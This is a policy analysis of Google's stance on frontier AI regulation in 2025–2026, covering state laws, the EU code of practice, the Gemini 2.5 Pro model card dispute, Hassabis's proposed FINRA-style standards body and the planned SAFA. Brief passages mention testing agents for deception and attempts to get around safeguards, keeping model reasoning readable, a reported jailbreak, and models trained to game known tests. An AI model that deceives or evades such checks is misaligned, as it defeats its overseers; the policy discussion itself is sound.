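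Google does not appear to have endorsed any of the three laws by name. In its June 2026 paper, Google wrote that it had backed state legislation on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, but it did not say which legislation or when. That description fits the California and New York laws. It does not mention audits, the main addition in the Illinois law, although Google endorsed annual audits in the same paper as part of a federal scheme.

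In New York, Google's parent company and Meta concentrated their lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The spending shows interest in the bill but not which changes Google wanted. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* recounts that the legislature's version contained an audit requirement, which was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, but it does not name Google as responsible.

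Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while Google did not immediately answer a reporter's request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, opposed the bill, as did NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. As with SB 1047, their opposition does not establish Google's own view, though Google could have stated its position publicly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

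NPR's September 2026 report on Google's work on state chatbot bills is evidence of how the company lobbies in the states, not of its position on frontier rules.

For frontier models, the "chaotic patchwork" Google complains about is so far mostly a prediction. The Illinois law largely tracks the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three as having effectively created a national compliance standard. A developer that reports an incident to both New York and California within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Google could fairly answer that a fourth or fifth state may pass a law that is less compatible with these three.

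### The European code of practice

Google faces heavier obligations in Europe. The EU's AI Act began to apply to new general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier the European Commission had published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that developers could sign to show how they would comply. Google announced on 30 July that it would sign.

Alongside the announcement, Kent Walker raised concerns that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He singled out departures from existing EU copyright law, steps that would delay approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Google had already raised the trade secrets concern in its March submission, which named the EU as a place considering overly broad disclosure rules.

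Signing the code was voluntary, but the duties underneath it are not. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing
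- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft

The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, 3% would be more than $10 billion.

The Act is binding regulation on all five counts, and much more expensive to break than SB 53. Google's signature on the code is weaker evidence of support than it looks, because a company that refused to sign would still have had to obey the Act and show its compliance another way. But Google did have a choice, since Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

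### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised to be open about how they did this, unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in assessing their models.

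Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, though its submission to the White House twelve days earlier had described model cards as an industry norm. It published a short model card on 16 April, and a version of 28 April mentioned external testing without naming the testers. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises.

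In the spring, Google responded that the March release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. After the letter, it said it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

Google can argue that it kept to the wording of the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for publishing a model's test results, but this is a poor defence of publishing them after release. Outsiders need the results when people start using a model, and calling a release experimental does not make the model less useful to someone who wants to misuse it. Google's later answer also addressed whether testing had happened, when the main complaint was about what Google had told the public and when.

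No authority could settle the argument because the promises were voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would require a transparency report before or at deployment, so a 22-day delay could bring a fine of up to $22 million for a single violation. Google could still argue that an experimental release was not a deployment, but it would have to persuade an attorney general or a court.

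## 2025 to 2026: Hassabis moves from "smart regulation" to a test that could become mandatory

In 2025, while Google's policy staff were asking the federal government to override state laws, Demis Hassabis was still calling for regulation in general terms. In a July 2026 essay, he proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release, and suggested that developers might later need to pass its tests before offering a model in the United States.

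### What Hassabis meant by "smart"

At the SXSW festival in London on 2 June 2025, Hassabis asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could follow the technology and its problems as they emerged, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025). City AM's *AI regulation needs to be smarter in the UK, urges Deepmind boss* reported that he did not want "regulation for the sake of it". He thought rules would need some international cooperation to be meaningful, because the technology crosses borders, but that such cooperation looked difficult given the politics of the time. At a summit in Paris that February, the US and Britain had refused to sign a declaration on AI that China, France and India supported.

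He repeated the phrase in Delhi in February 2026, telling the BBC that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks", according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). Almost anyone could agree with that, since it specifies no duty and leaves open which risks are real.

Hassabis explained his position better in a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published on 18 June. The conversation seems to date from May, in the week of Google's developer conference. He described the laboratories as being in a prisoners' dilemma, in which a company that takes longer to make its model safer loses ground to one that doesn't. He said changing this would take "some form of government involvement", but he thought ordinary regulation was too slow, and that rules written two years earlier would almost certainly have been wrong. He wanted something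 "light, fleet-footed" and "probably informed by the leading labs", since they see new developments first. He also admitted that leading scientists would not agree on a short list of necessary checks.

This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against duties that don't depend on the state of the technology, such as reporting a serious incident within a fixed number of days. Hassabis still had not said what a developer would have to do, but he told his audience he had some ideas and would probably talk about them later in the year.

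### The G7 lunch and the restrictions on Anthropic

On 17 June 2026, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules at a closed-door lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes this account to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. Most of the leaked details concern Amodei's position. He wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to exclude China.

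Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The lunch produced no binding commitments, and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to questions about it. It is therefore unclear whether Hassabis wanted the coalition's standards to be binding, or who would have enforced them. Brookings, a policy research institute, advised the G7 leaders to accept the executives' proposal only if it was changed to include government and civil society and to make the results enforceable.

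Five days before the lunch, with no agreed standards in place, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a reported jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline to comply, though it said the government's concern did not justify the step, Newsday (2026) reported. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. By early July, officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

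Hassabis told Axios that the restrictions were "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). But he already had his ideas when he spoke at Stanford and had spent months briefing the administration, other laboratory heads and European officials. The restrictions probably did more to make Washington receptive than to shape the plan. They also gave Google a commercial reason to support it, because a company can plan around a 30-day test more easily than around an overnight order.

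### The July essay

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the US establish a standards body funded mostly by industry. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act select models by computing power instead. A capability threshold would cover a small model that performs unusually well, but a model would have to be tested before anyone knew whether it was covered.

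The body would then test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It would test AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would also check for good practices such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's written reasoning readable to humans.

At first the body would develop these tests in consultation with the laboratories and revise them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write held-out tests, which developers do not see in advance. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them well without making it safer.

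The essay gives these elements very different force:

| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Publish model cards, secure internal systems, vet key staff, fund safety research | Voluntary: the essay would have laboratories "encouraged" to do this |
| Share a frontier model up to 30 days before release | Voluntary in the first stage |
| Pass the assessment before US deployment | Conditional: binding if the government formalises the scheme after the tests prove "effective and robust" |
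| Work with the body on critical vulnerabilities after release | Expected, with no stated sanction |
| Slow development together | Conditional: "if deemed necessary", with no stated decision-maker |

Nothing in the plan is binding at first. The requirement to pass could become binding later, but Hassabis wrote only that formalisation "could quickly follow". He did not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough, or set a deadline for that judgement. If the laboratories had much influence over it, the voluntary stage could last a long time.

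Suppose Google plans to release a new model on 1 June and it scores above the thresholds. In the voluntary stage, Google gives the standards body access on 2 May. The testers find that a persistent user can get the model to explain a difficult step in making a pathogen. They tell Google, which can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release, or go ahead on 1 June anyway. Google could have given the testers a week of access, or none, since the essay's 30 days is a maximum.

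In the mandatory stage, the same finding would presumably mean that the model failed, and Google could not deploy it in the US until it passed. Google might still be free to use the model internally or release it abroad, because the requirement applies to deployment in the US market. The essay leaves out what counts as failing, who would stop a release, whether Google could appeal, and what penalty it would face for releasing the model anyway.

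### What FINRA's supervisor adds

Hassabis modelled the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. The industry funds FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA inspects brokerage firms and can fine or expel them.

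Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Without this government backing, a firm could resign to escape a penalty, and members could write rules to suit themselves without being overruled. A frontier AI body would probably need an act of Congress to have the same powers. The essay calls for federal oversight but names no supervising agency and proposes no statute.

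The comparison with FINRA is also weaker on the tests themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former officials and policy researchers, points out that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. A certificate may be a poor guide to a system that its developer keeps changing. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would also be a prime target for spies, a problem FINRA has never had on that scale.

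Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares Hassabis's plan with those already published by the heads of the other two leading laboratories, Amodei and Sam Altman. All three plans involve outside testing, but only Amodei's would give a government agency the power to block a model's release from the first day. He wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

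### Hassabis's view or Google's

Hassabis published the essay on his own Substack page, and Axios called it a "personal manifesto", but the Council on Foreign Relations article refers to "Google's proposal". Hassabis signed the essay with his Google DeepMind title, so readers could reasonably assume that Google knew about it beforehand.

Google's policy staff had endorsed a similar institution a month earlier, in the company's June paper. That endorsement does not commit Google to a test that could keep Gemini off the American market, or to a coordinated slowdown. Google later joined talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about creating such a body, which is better evidence of company support than the essay. It is unclear whether Sundar Pichai or Kent Walker has adopted the essay's mandatory stage as company policy, so it is safest to treat that part as Hassabis's own view.

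### From a federal body to SAFA

For a few weeks, a federal version looked possible. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the essay, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent". Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

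The draft executive order then stalled for lack of support inside the administration, according to unnamed sources from the technology publication The Information, cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller Chinese account of the same reporting, attributes the delay to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

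OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details of the plan come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

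SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and decide who is qualified to audit a laboratory. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up, according to 李.

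The candidates for senior posts reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. For scientific adviser, the group was considering Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. The group does not appear to have launched or appointed anyone by early December 2026.

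SAFA could still improve on the White House commitments of 2023 by giving the companies common rules for testing and incident reports. But *谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, describes the planned standards as voluntary, and Stan notes that the reports set out no enforcement powers. In the example above, Google could fail a SAFA test and still release the model on 1 June. SAFA would therefore resemble the first stage of Hassabis's plan, without the federal supervisor meant to make the second stage possible. Congress could give SAFA's standards legal force later, but the plan does not depend on it.

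A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, was sceptical for another reason. This person suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by creating a new organisation.

### Whether Google would slow down

Hassabis's essay allowed for a slowdown if the standards body coordinated it. On 12 September, after a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic drew attention to the dangers of AI, Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development. Hassabis supported him, as did Altman and Musk, according to The Straits Times. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Huang called predictions of disaster irresponsible.

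Hassabis supported the call but did not promise that Google would train or release its models more slowly. Altman went further on 23 September, when he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Hassabis's position is closer to Pichai's in 2023, when he saw no effective way to pause without governments. It follows from the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described at Stanford. But with the federal plan stalled, a coordinated slowdown would mean an agreement among competitors, which creates a separate legal problem.

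### Capture and antitrust

Regulatory capture happens when companies come to control their regulator. Critics of the three laboratories' plans fear it because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed to get through a complicated certification process, while a startup may not have them. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, and wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them". Gomez also has an interest in the outcome because Cohere competes with these companies, but that doesn't refute his objection.

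One of the two protections against capture in Hassabis's proposal is an exemption for models below the frontier thresholds, so most startups and university researchers would face no new costs. However, a small company would lose the exemption just when its model became good enough to compete with Google's. This is hard to avoid, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a startup makes it. The choice of benchmarks would therefore be commercially important, and if Google's staff helped to make it, they would be helping to decide which rivals had to take the test.

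The other protection is the board, where the essay proposes seats for independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, without saying how many. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted an independent majority, which is a much stronger safeguard. FINRA's public governors already outnumber its industry governors, but the Council on Foreign Relations article notes a continuing concern that public members acquire conflicts of interest over time.

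The article's greater concern is funding. It compares laboratories paying for their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes separating the body's functions so that only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could fund shared testing equipment. It also calls for guaranteed access to models, because companies now grant access one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements. Hassabis's plan has industry provide most of the funding and does not separate the functions in this way, so the article's advice would change it substantially.

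According to 李, SAFA did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though its standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry feared that those developers would have little part in writing the standards.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Public statements in favour of the same policy do not by themselves prove an agreement, and shared safety tests are easier to defend than a joint decision to delay products. Government supervision can also help the defence. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking antitrust law, largely because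 the SEC supervised those rates. A SAFA without government oversight would find that argument harder to make.
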